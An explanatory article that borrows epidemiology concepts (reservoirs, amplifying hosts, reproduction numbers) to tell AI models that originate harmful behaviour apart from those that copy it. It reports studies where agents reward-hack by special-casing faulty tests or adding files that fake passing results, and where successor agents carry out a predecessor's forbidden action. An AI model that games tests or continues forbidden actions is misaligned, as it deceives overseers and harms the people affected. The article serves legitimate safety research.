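# Tracing which AI systems originate harmful behaviours and which only pass them on

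## What it means for an AI system to originate or pass on a behaviour

When the same harmful behaviour appears in many AI systems, some of them may have produced it unprompted, while others picked it up from a message, a file, a user's prompt or their training data. Telling these apart is a problem of attribution. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when a disease infects several species and they have to work out which species keeps it going and which only multiplies it. No established, named field studies the AI version. The relevant work is spread across AI safety, computer security, disease ecology and the philosophy of mind, and most of it does not cite the rest.

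Two coding models show the contrast. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. They had it read synthetic documents about how a testing program works, then rewarded it whenever its code passed the tests. The model learned to submit an extra configuration file that makes failing tests appear to pass, although its instructions never mentioned the trick. The researchers then gave samples of its code, written for other problems, to Claude Opus 4.7, a far stronger model from Anthropic. With ten samples, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of the programs it wrote. When the samples came from a version of the small model trained with only the documents or only the rewards, the models that saw them almost never cheated.

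Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. A model's weights are the numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a finished model's weights using a smaller, chosen set of examples.

In the case above, the small model originated the cheat and Claude Opus 4.7 adopted it. A system originates a behaviour when it produces it without having been shown it by another system, a user or a document in the current context. A system adopts a behaviour when it takes it up after exposure, and propagates it when it then exposes others, who may adopt it too. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between originating and adopting an unsafe strategy in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, and build an epidemic model on it.

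Saying that a model originated a behaviour is a claim only about the current context, meaning the text that the model processes during one run. It leaves open where the raw material came from. The Qwen model, for example, had read about the testing software before it cheated, so it hardly invented the trick from nothing. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses the term "emergence misattribution" for the mistake of treating deception in a new setting as proof that the model developed the strategy independently, when training data or the prompt may have supplied it. The paper compares such a model to a person who reads out a misleading script.

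### Reservoirs, amplifiers and dead ends

Japanese encephalitis, a viral brain infection of Asia and the western Pacific, has a host in each of the standard roles. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) explains in *Japanese Encephalitis* that *Culex* mosquitoes carry the virus between animals, chiefly wading birds and pigs, and from them to people. This makes the mosquito the vector. Wading birds are the natural reservoir, in which the virus persists. Pigs are amplifying hosts. The virus reaches high levels in a pig's blood for three to five days, according to *Managing Japanese Encephalitis Virus as a Veterinary Infectious Disease* (2025), and in that time one pig can infect many mosquitoes. People are dead-end hosts, who fall ill but have too little virus in their blood to infect mosquitoes that bite them.

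The distinction between an amplifying host and a reservoir is not always clear. On another page, *Transmission of Japanese Encephalitis Virus*, the CDC describes both pigs and wading birds as "amplifying hosts or natural reservoirs". Pigs, which amplify the virus, may also do part of what a reservoir does. *Recent advances in Japanese encephalitis* describes evidence that pigs can infect one another through secretions from the nose and mouth, without mosquitoes, which could explain how the virus survives the winter in pig herds.

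*Identifying Reservoirs of Infection* (Haydon and colleagues, 2002) defines a reservoir as one or more connected populations or environments in which an infection can persist permanently and from which it reaches a target population, the one that people want to protect. A population can therefore be a reservoir only in relation to a target. Spotted hyenas on the Serengeti appear to maintain their own strain of rabies, but nobody has found that strain causing disease in another species, so the hyenas do not count as a reservoir under this definition. Some ecologists use a narrower definition. *Bridge hosts, a missing link for disease ecology in multi-host systems* excludes populations that pass an infection to the target without helping to maintain it.

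### Three questions inside the word "source"

People looking for the source of a behaviour may want to know where it first arose, what keeps it in circulation, or what multiplies it. Identifying a reservoir answers only the second of these questions.

The three were different in the Nipah virus outbreak, which caused 246 reported cases of encephalitis in Malaysia and Singapore between September 1998 and April 1999, mostly among pig farmers and abattoir workers. Fruit bats keep the virus in circulation, and pigs multiplied it. *Agricultural intensification, priming for persistence and the emergence of Nipah virus* (Pulliam, Epstein and colleagues, 2011) traces the start of the outbreak to one large pig farm where mango trees stood right beside the sties. Investigators later found nine confirmed or probable human cases from January 1997 to May 1998, before anyone knew that the disease existed,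 so the index case, which is the first case an investigation identifies, came well after the first that occurred.

In Pulliam and colleagues' model of the farm, the virus spread quickly through the pigs in early 1997, ran out of animals to infect and died out. Bats probably brought it back some months later. By then many piglets carried antibodies from their mothers, which wore off at about 14 weeks of age. This steady supply of newly susceptible animals let the virus persist without the bats until the whole herd was culled in March 1999, so the pigs had gone from amplifying the virus to being a source of it themselves. Human cases stopped once the infected herds were gone, as *Recurrent Zoonotic Transmission of Nipah Virus into Humans, Bangladesh, 2001–2007* records, even though bats in the region still carried the virus.

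Something similar may happen among AI models. Hu and colleagues also ran chains in which each model worked from the code of the one before it, so the model that started the cheat took no part after the first step. On problems that a clean model solves at most half of the time, cheating persisted in several chains. In one set of chains, made up of copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, cheating increased, and the comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive. Someone who inspected only the end of such a chain would find plenty of cheating but no trace of the model that began it. Calling those copies a reservoir would go too far, though, because honest solutions generally diluted the cheat on the full set of problems, and persistence through a short chain of hard problems doesn't show that the cheat would last indefinitely.

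### Origin as an event and as a rate

AI models can produce the same behaviour independently in many sessions that have no contact with one another (a session is one run of a model with its own context), whereas pigs get Nipah virus only by infection. The online essay *Persona Parasitology* suggests that the closest biological analogue is prions, which are misfolded proteins that can arise spontaneously and then convert other proteins to their own shape.

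Each chain of copying still has a first case, but the behaviour as a whole may have thousands of them, and then the useful quantity is an origination rate: the probability *p* that a clean session starts the behaviour on one opportunity. In the model of Wu and colleagues, if there are *M* independent opportunities with the same *p*, the chance of at least one start is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*,

which is roughly *Mp* as long as that product is small. Take a *p* of one in 100,000. A single run will almost never show the behaviour, 100,000 runs will show it at least once with a probability of 63%, and a million runs practically always will. Real opportunities are not independent, as Wu and colleagues point out, because shared prompts and common model versions make failures cluster. At the same average rate, clustering makes a start in any given batch of runs less likely than the formula suggests,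 but when starts do come they come several at a time.

Rates this low are hard to measure. Wu and colleagues gave each model 20 ordinary tasks and, in their main comparison of four models, saw at most one harmful action per model. Even if a model takes no harmful actions in 20 tasks, its true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

The rate at which agents originate a behaviour depends on their instructions as well as on the model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass and which the instructions forbade them to trick. When agents saw no example of cheating, they cheated in 4 of 68 cases. When the instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated. The added sentence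 raised the rate more than sevenfold, but all 30 agents still count as originators because it describes the grading and does not show them a cheat.

A behaviour with an appreciable origination rate can begin again in the next clean session, so removing every existing copy may not end it the way clearing an infection from every host and reservoir ends a disease.

### What counts as the host

What counts as a single host is usually clear in epidemiology but debatable for AI systems. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses which entity would have a mind if a language model has one, and the candidates it considers are equally useful for attributing behaviours. The model is an abstract function defined by its architecture and weights. A physical instance is a piece of hardware running the model, and a virtual instance is the model as it takes part in one conversation. Hardware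 is a poor choice of host because successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip handles several conversations at once.

Weights are the natural host for a behaviour that training put there, since every session of the Qwen model started out with its cheat. For behaviour that spreads through text, Wu and colleagues treat the session as the host. Two sessions of one model can be in different states at the same time, one clean and one cheating, with the same weights. Vaid's results support this choice. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%, so most of the habit did not carry over to the new session.

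A persona, the character that a model plays, is another candidate. *The Pando Problem* points out that the weights behind the polite assistant Claude could equally support a sneaky character, which it proposes calling Fraud. A similar character can also appear in different models, so personas and models don't correspond one to one. *Persona Parasitology* treats the persona as a symptom of a replicating pattern of information that can exist in both models and people. On that view, a sincere and friendly persona may belong to a pattern that does harm as it spreads.

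Some hosts are not AI systems. A user can carry a prompt from one chatbot to another, and a shared file can hold a cheat long after the session that wrote it has ended. Haydon and colleagues include environments in their definition of a reservoir, so a file could in principle belong to one. A training environment with a leaky test can produce the same cheat in one model after another, which makes it more like a farm layout with mango trees over the pigsties than like an animal.

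Which system counts as the originator of a behaviour depends on what is treated as the host. In another of Vaid's experiments, agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code. Of the agents that saw a cheat in the record labelled "accepted", 94% cheated. If the host is a set of weights, there was only one, gpt-5.6-luna, and it produced all the cheating without picking it up from another host. If each session is a host, there were many originators as well as adopters, since a third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. If the record is the host, it kept the cheat available from one round to the next. If the task is the host, the source was its faulty test, which made the cheat possible. All of these descriptions are true, but the session is usually the most convenient unit for questions about spread, because it is the smallest thing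 that can change from not cheating to cheating.

### Four routes of spread

A behaviour passes most directly through text that a session reads while it works, such as a message, a plan, a tool's output or a teammate's code. Hu and colleagues found that cheating can pass between models even through advice. When the Qwen model wrote only the plan and another model wrote the code, every model they tested in the coding role produced some cheats. Almost none did when the plan came from a model that didn't cheat.

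Stored memory and files carry a behaviour from one session to the next. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies ideas that spread from agent to agent by persuasion, and reports that agents wrote files that preserved such an idea after a reset wiped their context. The connection can also be unintended. Wu and colleagues started two supposedly separate environments with the default settings of a public evaluation tool, placed a message in one, and read it from the other.

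The third route is through users, who carry behaviours between AI systems. They copy prompts that produce a behaviour they like, post them on forums and paste them into other systems. The best-known case is the Spiral personas, AI characters that encourage their users to spread them.

Behaviour can also pass between AI systems through training data, which is slower but has a deeper effect. Text that AI systems leave on the internet can end up in a later model's training data and change its weights. That model may then show the behaviour in a clean session. By the definition above, it will count as an originator, even though its lineage (its line of descent through shared weights, fine-tuning or another model's outputs) took the behaviour from outside. The label "originated" must therefore always be given with the level at which it holds, such as the model or its lineage.

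### Why two systems may behave alike

Two AI systems may show the same odd behaviour for several reasons. One may have got it from the other (transmission). Both may have inherited it from the same base weights, which developers then fine-tuned into separate systems (common descent). Both may have received a common input, such as the same prompt, file or faulty test. Or each may have developed it separately because the task rewards it (independent invention).

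These explanations predict different things. Cutting the channel between two systems stops transmission but doesn't affect the other causes. Common descent predicts that the behaviour will appear in clean sessions of related models and be rarer in unrelated ones under the same conditions. Experimenters can identify a common input by changing it, as Vaid did with the sentence about acceptance. Researchers mostly infer independent invention by ruling out the other explanations, so it is a weak conclusion unless someone has looked hard for them.

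Matching details are only limited help in identifying copied behaviour. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote original code, including those that could see a working cheat and took the idea from it.

The categories can also be hard to tell apart. Hu and colleagues trained four base models separately, and all four learned to cheat, using different tricks. A common input explains this at least as well as independent invention does, because all four had read documents about the same testing software and earned their rewards from the same leaky tests. It is similarly unclear why OpenAI's agents gathered on message boards without permission in 2026. Wu and colleagues list a hidden channel between sessions, common task inputs, independent discovery and information already on the public web as possible explanations, and the gathering alone is not enough evidence to choose among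 them.

A single outbreak can have more than one cause. In networks of 256 agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours, Vaid found that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. But on a second programming problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, even though each network had a planted cheater. The task therefore strongly affected whether agents cheated, even before they saw their neighbours' code. This means the gap between 44% and 2% doesn't show that transmission alone caused nearly all the cheating among exposed agents.

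## How epidemiologists tell a reservoir from an amplifying host

A reservoir and an amplifying host can look alike in a survey, because both may contain many infected animals. If the host lost all contact with other species, the pathogen would persist in a population that can maintain the infection but eventually die out in one that only amplifies it. Epidemiologists can rarely isolate a population this way, so they rely on indirect evidence and on calculations of what would happen if they did.

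### Targets, sources and maintenance populations

Haydon and colleagues built the framework in *Identifying Reservoirs of Infection* around the target population. A source population infects the target directly. A maintenance population can sustain the pathogen indefinitely without outside reinfection. It must be larger than a critical community size, because in smaller populations the number of infected hosts repeatedly falls to low levels and the pathogen eventually dies out by chance. Several populations that are each too small may still sustain the pathogen by reinfecting one another, forming a maintenance community.

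A source does not have to be a maintenance population. Foot-and-mouth disease persists indefinitely in African buffalo herds, but impala may be an important source of infection for cattle. Haydon and colleagues count the impala as part of the reservoir because they infect the target. Ashford (2003), in *When Is a Reservoir Not a Reservoir?*, prefers to define a reservoir as the ecological system in which the agent survives indefinitely, regardless of what the agent goes on to infect, and reserves the term "reservoir host" for animals essential to that system. This definition excludes the impala. The choice matters in practice because clearing the infection from impala might protect some cattle but would leave it in the buffalo.

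Neither definition includes a separate category for amplifying hosts. Amplification refers to how many new infections a host causes, and a host that causes many may or may not belong to the maintenance community.

The most conclusive test for a reservoir is ring-fencing, or stopping all transmission into the target population. If the infection then disappears from the target, a source outside the target was maintaining it. Lyme disease would vanish from people if ticks stopped carrying the bacteria to them from other animals, so it must have a reservoir. Ring-fencing can't reveal an outside reservoir when the target maintains the infection by itself, and it is impractical when nobody knows where the infection comes from. Complete ring-fencing is rare, so even the best-understood reservoirs usually lack conclusive proof.

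### Evidence that pointed to the wrong host

In the 1950s, researchers isolated the parasite that causes Rhodesian sleeping sickness from a single bushbuck, a kind of antelope. This led people to assume that wildlife was the main reservoir, and to cull wild animals widely. Researchers did not identify cattle as reservoir hosts until 1966, and control programmes later turned to treating cattle with drugs.

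The bushbuck was infected, but an infected animal may not transmit the infection. *Modelling to infer the role of animals in gambiense human African trypanosomiasis*, a study of another form of sleeping sickness, adds that an animal that infects others belongs to a maintenance reservoir only if the infection would persist in animals after disappearing from people.

Counting infected animals can overstate or understate a population's role as a reservoir. A survey that finds antibodies in most of a population may have been taken at the end of a single outbreak. A low count may come from a disease that kills its hosts quickly, or from a few carriers that stay infectious for a long time. In Zimbabwe, jackals accounted for more than a quarter of confirmed animal rabies cases, but some researchers used mathematical models to suggest that the disease would die out among them without frequent reintroduction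 from elsewhere. Others argued that jackal epidemics could sustain themselves in certain areas. Haydon and colleagues proposed settling the question by vaccinating dogs on a large scale. If rabies continued in jackals once it had gone from dogs, the jackals or other wild carnivores would have to be maintaining it.

A possible reservoir can also go unnoticed for decades, as happened with Guinea worm, a parasite long thought of as a human problem. Reported human cases fell from 892,055 in 1989 to fewer than 100 in 2015. Then progress stalled, and researchers found the worm in dogs. An animal source makes little visible difference while people cause most human infections, but it becomes important when control has almost succeeded.

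Uneven sampling is another source of error. Three species of field mouse dominate the European evidence that *Apodemus* mice carry human diseases, but *Small rodents, huge impact*, a review from July 2026, warns that this may partly reflect where researchers chose to look. Similarly, if nobody has sampled the true source, a reconstruction from pathogen genes will assign its infections to one of the sampled populations. The same could easily happen with AI systems, where an investigator may have full transcripts from one developer's models and none from another's.

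### Combining evidence and using interventions

Viana, Mancy and colleagues (2014) argue in *Assembling evidence for identifying reservoirs of infection* that no single kind of evidence is likely to identify a reservoir on its own. They classify diseases by how often infection enters the target population from outside and by the reproduction number, which is the average number of new cases that each case causes within that population. If this number is above 1, an outbreak can grow. If it is between zero and 1, each introduction starts a short chain of cases that soon ends. In a dead-end host, it is zero.

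If introductions arrive faster than chains of transmission in the target population end, the target always has cases and appears to maintain the infection, although it doesn't. Viana and colleagues call this pattern pseudo-endemic and give distemper in Serengeti wildlife as an example. It is hard to distinguish from true persistence using case counts alone. Genetic data can help, because separate introductions leave separate lineages circulating at the same time.

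Epidemiologists also recommend treating control measures as experiments. In New Zealand, poisoning possums reduced new bovine tuberculosis infections in deer to almost nothing, so the deer were not maintaining the disease. In Spain, the disease persisted in wild boar that had been fenced off from livestock for over 20 years, which indicates that the boar were maintaining it. A ten-year trial of badger culling across 3,000 square kilometres of England gave a less clear answer, because culling changes how the surviving badgers move and behave. This makes it hard to separate the effect of having fewer badgers from the effect of disturbing them.

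Several kinds of evidence pointed to domestic dogs as the maintenance population for rabies in northern Tanzania. Long-term records suggested that the disease could persist in dense dog populations, genetic data showed a single variant circulating in many species, and infections that spread from dogs to wild carnivores started only short chains of transmission.

### Splitting the reproduction number by host

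When several host species share an infection, an average reproduction number does not show which of them is responsible. Epidemiologists therefore use a next-generation matrix, a table with one row and one column for each type of host. *Modelling West Nile virus transmission risk in Europe* defines the entry in row *i* and column *j* as the number of hosts of type *i* that one newly infected host of type *j* infects. The overall reproduction number, R₀, is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is the factor by which cases multiply from one generation to the next once the mix of host types among them has settled.

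*How to find natural reservoir hosts from endemic prevalence* (Nishiura, Hoye and colleagues, 2009) derives two further numbers from the matrix. The host-specific number *U* is what the reproduction number would be if only one host, or group of hosts, were present. The host-excluded number *Q* is what it would be if that host or group were absent. A host with *U* above 1 can maintain the infection alone. The reservoir community is the smallest group with *U* above 1 and *Q* below 1, which means the infection persists with this group alone and dies out without it.

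Japanese encephalitis is one of their illustrations. Neither pigs nor *Culex* mosquitoes can maintain the virus alone, but if *U* for the pair is above 1, they form a reservoir community together. An amplifying host can thus be essential to persistence without being a maintenance host. (The illustration leaves out wading birds, the natural reservoir.)

Nishiura and colleagues then applied the method to bird flu, using 71,859 samples from 47 species of waterbird. They sorted the waterfowl and waders into five groups, of which mallards had the highest infection rate. A five-by-five matrix has 25 entries, but five infection rates can determine at most five unknowns, so the rest had to come from assumptions about which birds mix with which. The researchers tried four patterns of mixing, and all four fitted the data equally well. Mallards could maintain the virus alone under three of them, with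 *U* between 1.01 and 1.13, but not under the fourth, where *U* was 0.96. Only mallards and other dabbling ducks combined could maintain it under all four. Their joint *U* was at least 1.11, while *Q* for the remaining birds was at most 0.65.

Fenton, Streicker and colleagues (2015), in *Are All Hosts Created Equal?*, ask for more data: the infection rate in each species, how many animals there are, how many parasite eggs or spores an infected animal sheds, and how far the species share the same ground. Their formula for the reproduction number of species *i* on its own comes down to

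R_i = 1 / ((1 − P_i) × W_i).

P_i is the fraction of the species that is infected. W_i is the total infection pressure on the species divided by the pressure from its own members. Suppose that 20% of a species is infected. If all the infection comes from its own members, W is 1 and R is 1.25, so the species can maintain the parasite. If half comes from another species, W is 2 and R is 0.625, so it can't. The same fraction infected can therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on a contact rate that field workers can seldom measure.

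This method distinguishes three patterns of sharing. In spillover, one host maintains the parasite and infects others that couldn't maintain it themselves. In facultative sharing, either of two hosts could maintain it alone. In obligate sharing, the hosts can maintain it only together. Fenton and colleagues tested the approach on eight gut parasites in four North American rodent species. Four of the parasites clearly had a dominant host, which could maintain them almost regardless of how much the species mixed. One tapeworm probably needed several hosts. Another parasite, *Eimeria* A, could probably survive in deer mice even if its main host, the white-footed mouse, disappeared. Fenton and colleagues present these results only as an illustration, partly because measuring infection rates accurately would take longer-term sampling. They also warn that parasites that look alike may be different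 species, each with a single host.

*Identifying Transmission Cycles at the Human-Animal Interface* (Funk, Nishiura and colleagues, 2013) applied a similar analysis to sleeping sickness in Bipindi, Cameroon. The analysis suggested that human infections were unlikely to persist there without animals, although many researchers had thought that people were the main hosts maintaining the disease.

Both Nishiura's and Fenton's methods assume that infection rates have settled at a steady level. Viana and colleagues object to this assumption. They also object that matrix methods test only whether a number exceeds 1, which ignores the role of chance in extinction. Fenton and colleagues tested the steady-state assumption in simulations and found that their estimates were robust to changes in host numbers, except when the numbers of all species fluctuated widely and in sync. That exception may matter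 for AI systems, since use of different models probably rises and falls together with working hours.

### The same mathematics for AI sessions

Wu and colleagues adapt these tools to AI agents by placing each session in one of four states. A session is susceptible (S) while its context is clean. It is exposed (E) once it has received a fragment of unsafe behaviour but has not yet continued it. It is infected (I) when it can act on the behaviour and pass it on. It is recovered (R) when it has returned to normal or an operator has contained it, for example by quarantining or resetting it, so a recovered session has not necessarily corrected itself.

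| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p_init | Origination probability: the chance that a clean session turns to the unsafe behaviour by itself on one decision |
| q_prop(z) | Adoption probability: the chance that an exposed session continues the behaviour, given a "dose" z |
| z | What the session received: how much of the original text, where the text breaks off, and whether it includes a complete action |
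| λ_a→b | Contact rate: how often one infected session of model a passes material to sessions of model b |
| γ_a | Recovery rate: how quickly infected sessions of model a correct themselves or are contained |
| K_ba | The average number of new cases in model b caused by one case in model a |
| R₀ | The reproduction number, which is the largest eigenvalue of K |

An infected session of model *a* stays infected for an average time of 1/γ_a. In that time it reaches λ_a→b/γ_a sessions of model *b*, and some of them adopt the behaviour. This gives

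K_ba = (λ_a→b / γ_a) × (average of q_prop).

If a session stays infected for two hours, reaches three sessions of another model each hour, and each of those has a 10% chance of adopting the behaviour, the entry is 3 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.6. The entry would also be 0.6 if the session reached only one session of that model in those two hours, with a 60% chance of adoption. We can therefore use the matrix to predict how far a behaviour will spread, but not to explain why. Similarly, Streicker, Fenton and Pedersen (2013), in *Differential sources of host species heterogeneity*, note that a host species can dominate transmission because many of its members are infected, because it is abundant, or because each infected animal is highly infectious, and that each case may need different control measures.

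The origination probability does not appear in K at all. It determines how many seeds there are, a seed being a case that arises without copying, while K determines what follows from each one. If a list *v* gives the number of seeds in each model, the first generation of copies is K*v*, the next is K²*v*, and so on. As long as R₀ is below 1, the expected number of cases of each type, including the seeds, is

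*v* + K*v* + K²*v* + … = (I − K)⁻¹*v*,

where I is the identity matrix, not the infected state. Adding up the entries gives the expected cascade size.

Wu and colleagues' experiment covers a single handoff from one session to another. They did not measure the contact and recovery rates, K or R₀, which would require experiments on whole groups of monitored agents. They caution that limited capacity, repeated contact between the same sessions and shared causes of failure can shift the threshold for a cascade.

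### An invented example with two models

Suppose that two models, A and B, spread a behaviour to each other at the following rates. The numbers are invented.

| | From one case of A | From one case of B |
|---|---|---|
| New cases of A | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| New cases of B | 0.6 | 0.7 |

A case in either model causes 0.9 new cases in total, so the reproduction number is 0.9. One seed leads to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 cases including itself, on average. If the seed is in A, about 3.3 of the 10 cases are in A and 6.7 in B. If the seed is in B, about 2.2 are in A and 7.8 in B.

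Now let A originate the behaviour nine times a month and B once. The results, rounded, are:

| Per month | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 9 | 1 |
| All cases | 32 | 68 |
| New cases it causes directly | 29 | 61 |
| Cases in chains that it started | 90 | 10 |

Of the 100 cases, 90 belong to chains that began in A, but someone who only counts cases will blame B, which has more than two thirds of them. B acts as the amplifying host, since most of the copying is from its sessions. The two models are not a reservoir, either separately or together, because the behaviour would die out without new seeds. It is always present because new seeds keep arriving. Viana and colleagues describe this pseudo-endemic pattern, except that here the introductions come from the models themselves.

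The case counts are not enough to establish any of this, because they would also be 32 and 68 if each model had originated all of its cases, with no session copying another.

Chain sizes would also vary widely around the average. If the number of new cases per case follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random events, 41% of seeds cause no further case, and more than half of all chains stop at one or two cases. A few long chains bring the average up to 10. The total from one month's seeds would have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 95, so a month with few cases would be weak evidence that anything had improved.

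If one case of B causes 0.9 new B cases instead of 0.7, the two models can sustain the behaviour together, although neither could alone. The reproduction number is 0.3 for A alone and 0.9 for B alone, but about 1.06 for the two together. Each case of B leads directly to 0.9 new cases of B and, through A, to another 0.17, for a total above 1. Testing each model only among copies of itself would miss this. In Fenton's terms this is obligate sharing, and in Nishiura's the two models form a reservoir community with no maintenance host.

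This close to the threshold, cases would double only about every 12 generations, and under the same Poisson assumption about nine in ten seeds would still die out.

### How well the comparison with disease holds

AI sessions differ from animals in ways that affect these calculations, most obviously because sessions reset. An operator can close every session at once, which would wipe out a behaviour that existed only in the sessions' contexts. But a session can leave files behind, so it may go on infecting others after it counts as recovered. Fenton's model offers a way to account for this, because its parasites spread through eggs or spores that animals leave in the environment and that die off at their own rate. Treating a shared file as another host, with its own row and column in the matrix, would include it in the calculation.

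Lasting immunity is less of a problem. Wu and colleagues let a reset session become susceptible again, and Nishiura and colleagues made a similar assumption about ducks, which can catch flu repeatedly. Without immunity, a behaviour with a reproduction number above 1 does not die out by running out of susceptible hosts, the way Nipah virus did in its first wave on the Malaysian pig farm. In a single well-mixed population, the infected fraction settles at 1 − 1/R₀, which is between 5 and 6% for a reproduction number of 1.06. Retraining can make a model more resistant, but it changes every later session of that model at once, so it is better represented as a change to the matrix than as individual hosts recovering.

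Behaviours that recombine are harder to account for. A session can take the idea of a cheat from one source and a justification from another, then write its own code. Influenza is a partial parallel because its genome has eight segments that can be reshuffled. Causey and Edwards (2008), in *Ecology of Avian Influenza Virus in Birds*, count 144 possible subtypes, which may differ in how readily they infect different hosts. But virologists can identify a subtype by its surface proteins, whereas nobody has an agreed way to decide whether two cheats are variants of one behaviour or separate behaviours. A model with a single infected state, such as that of Wu and colleagues, groups different cheats together unless the investigator defines a case narrowly. If the definition is too broad, independent inventions will look like transmission, much as a biologist might mistake two similar parasites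 for one with several hosts.

When a disease keeps returning to a population too small to maintain it, Haydon and colleagues can infer that there is a reservoir. The ring-fencing test doesn't support that inference for a behaviour that a model can originate, because the model can keep seeding new cases itself. In the first version of the invented example, B would still have about 3.3 cases a month if it were cut off from A, and an investigator might look for a hidden source that doesn't exist. Isolating B's sessions from one another as well would leave only the one case a month that B originates by itself.

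## Experiments that measure starting and copying separately

The invented example used assumed rates of starting and copying for each model. Experimenters can measure the real rates, which can't be worked out from a count of cases, by giving some sessions a clean context and others a context that already contains the behaviour. Three groups did this in the autumn of 2026, and all found models that rarely start a harmful behaviour but often copy it.

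### Taking over a task that has already gone wrong

Wu and colleagues, a security team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, tested copying with a benchmark called RogueHandoff-20. It has 20 scenarios, such as handling a customer refund, preserving records for a lawsuit or shutting down a model. In each scenario the agent has four tools. Two only look up information, and they show the agent which action is forbidden. The third carries out the forbidden action, and the fourth completes the task safely. A log that the agent can't alter records every change it makes. The researchers counted a run as harmful only if the agent carried out the forbidden action, not if it just proposed the action or tried and failed.

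Each model went through every scenario three times: with a legitimate task, with a direct request to do the harmful thing, and as the successor to another agent. The earlier agent had received the same harmful request, looked up the facts and called the harmful tool, but had not yet got a result. The successor's only new instruction was "Continue". A version of Qwen3.8-27B with weakened safeguards served as the earlier agent, because unsafe behaviour is hard to collect on demand.

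| Model | Harm on normal task | Harm on direct request | Harm after taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash (call as text) | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (call as text) | 0% | 21% | 53% |

"Call as text" in the table means that the service rejected a history ending in an unfinished tool call, so the researchers wrote the call out in words. They reached GPT-5.5 through a third-party provider, which blocked three of the model's 60 runs.

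The inherited history includes the harmful request, so some of the harm after taking over comes from complying with that request. Qwen3.8-27B complied with 90% of the direct requests, so the earlier agent's work could not raise its rate of harm much. The first DeepSeek row is better evidence of copying. In nine scenarios the model did harm only when it took over, and in none did the reverse happen. GLM-5.3 was nearly as consistent, with seven scenarios against none. For Qwen3.8-27B the split was two against one, which could easily be chance.

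A finished action seems to have influenced the models more than a line of reasoning did. When the researchers cut the histories off part-way, GLM-5.3-flash did harm in 6 of 60 runs. All six were among the 22 runs cut at a complete tool call, rather than the 38 cut in the middle of reasoning or text. DeepSeek-v4-flash did no harm with any partial history, but that hardly counts as resistance, because it never completed a task safely either. It timed out in 22 of its 60 runs and left the other 38 unresolved.

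### What 20 clean runs can show

Only one of the six rows has any harm on normal tasks, but that is weak evidence that the models seldom originate it. If a model does harm with probability *p* on each task, it will get through 20 tasks without harm with probability (1 − *p*)^20. This equals 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%,

which is where the 14% limit mentioned earlier comes from. A model that did harm on one task in eight would still have about a 7% chance of a perfect score. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean runs, and ruling out one in 100,000 would take about 300,000. DeepSeek's single harmful run in 20 is compatible with a rate as high as 22%.

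High rates are easier to estimate. GLM-5.3-flash did harm least often after taking over, in 8 of 20 runs, which puts its true rate between 19% and 64%. Even the bottom of that range is above 13.9%, so the small sample is enough to show that it does harm more often after taking over than on normal tasks, but not how much more often, since the ratio could be three or three thousand.

Another problem is that the seed was artificial. All the histories came from one modified model that was following a harmful request. An agent that goes wrong by itself would leave a history without such a request, and perhaps in a different style. It is hard to guess which way this biases the result, but artificial seeds may make copying look rarer than it is. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents copied a cheat in 48 of 84 cases when another agent had written it, but in only 11 of 84 when the experimenters had.

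The benchmark also stops after one hand-off. A model could carry out an inherited plan every time and still be a dead-end host if no other session read its output.

### Cheating alone and in a team

Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, studied milder misbehaviour with far larger samples. The 17 experiments were preregistered, meaning that the design, sample size and analysis of each were fixed in writing before it began. They involved 20,111 agents, counting each live session once for every round in which it submitted work. Four fifths of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

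The problems came from a benchmark called ImpossibleBench, and each included one faulty test that correct code can't pass. Agents typically cheated by checking for that test's input and returning the wrong answer the test required. The instructions forbade this and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they could not complete the task as specified, so they always had an honest option.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file of everyone's submissions. In the first round, while the file was still empty and agents had nobody to copy, 133 of 408 (33%) cheated. The increase came from a difference in instructions rather than from being in a team. The team instructions included the sentence described earlier, that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and the original instructions for lone agents did not.

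In later rounds, 94% of the agents that could see an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those whose file held only honest work. This gap probably overstates the effect of exposure. A file could contain a cheat only if a teammate had already cheated, which was more likely on problems that invite cheating, so the two groups probably worked on different mixes of problems.

Planting the cheats avoids this difficulty because the experimenter decides which agents see one. Vaid planted records with and without an accepted cheat, and a single accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating by gpt-5.6-luna from 44% to 96%. This increase is smaller than the one from 4% to 94%, mainly because far more of the unexposed agents cheated.

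The habit also carried over to new problems within the same conversation, but hardly at all to a fresh agent. So an agent that adopts a cheat during a session can keep producing new examples for others to copy.

### Permission or method

A teammate's cheat could spread because it shows that the group tolerates cheating, or because it shows how to cheat. Vaid tried to separate these explanations by keeping the cheat the same and changing what was written about it in the record.

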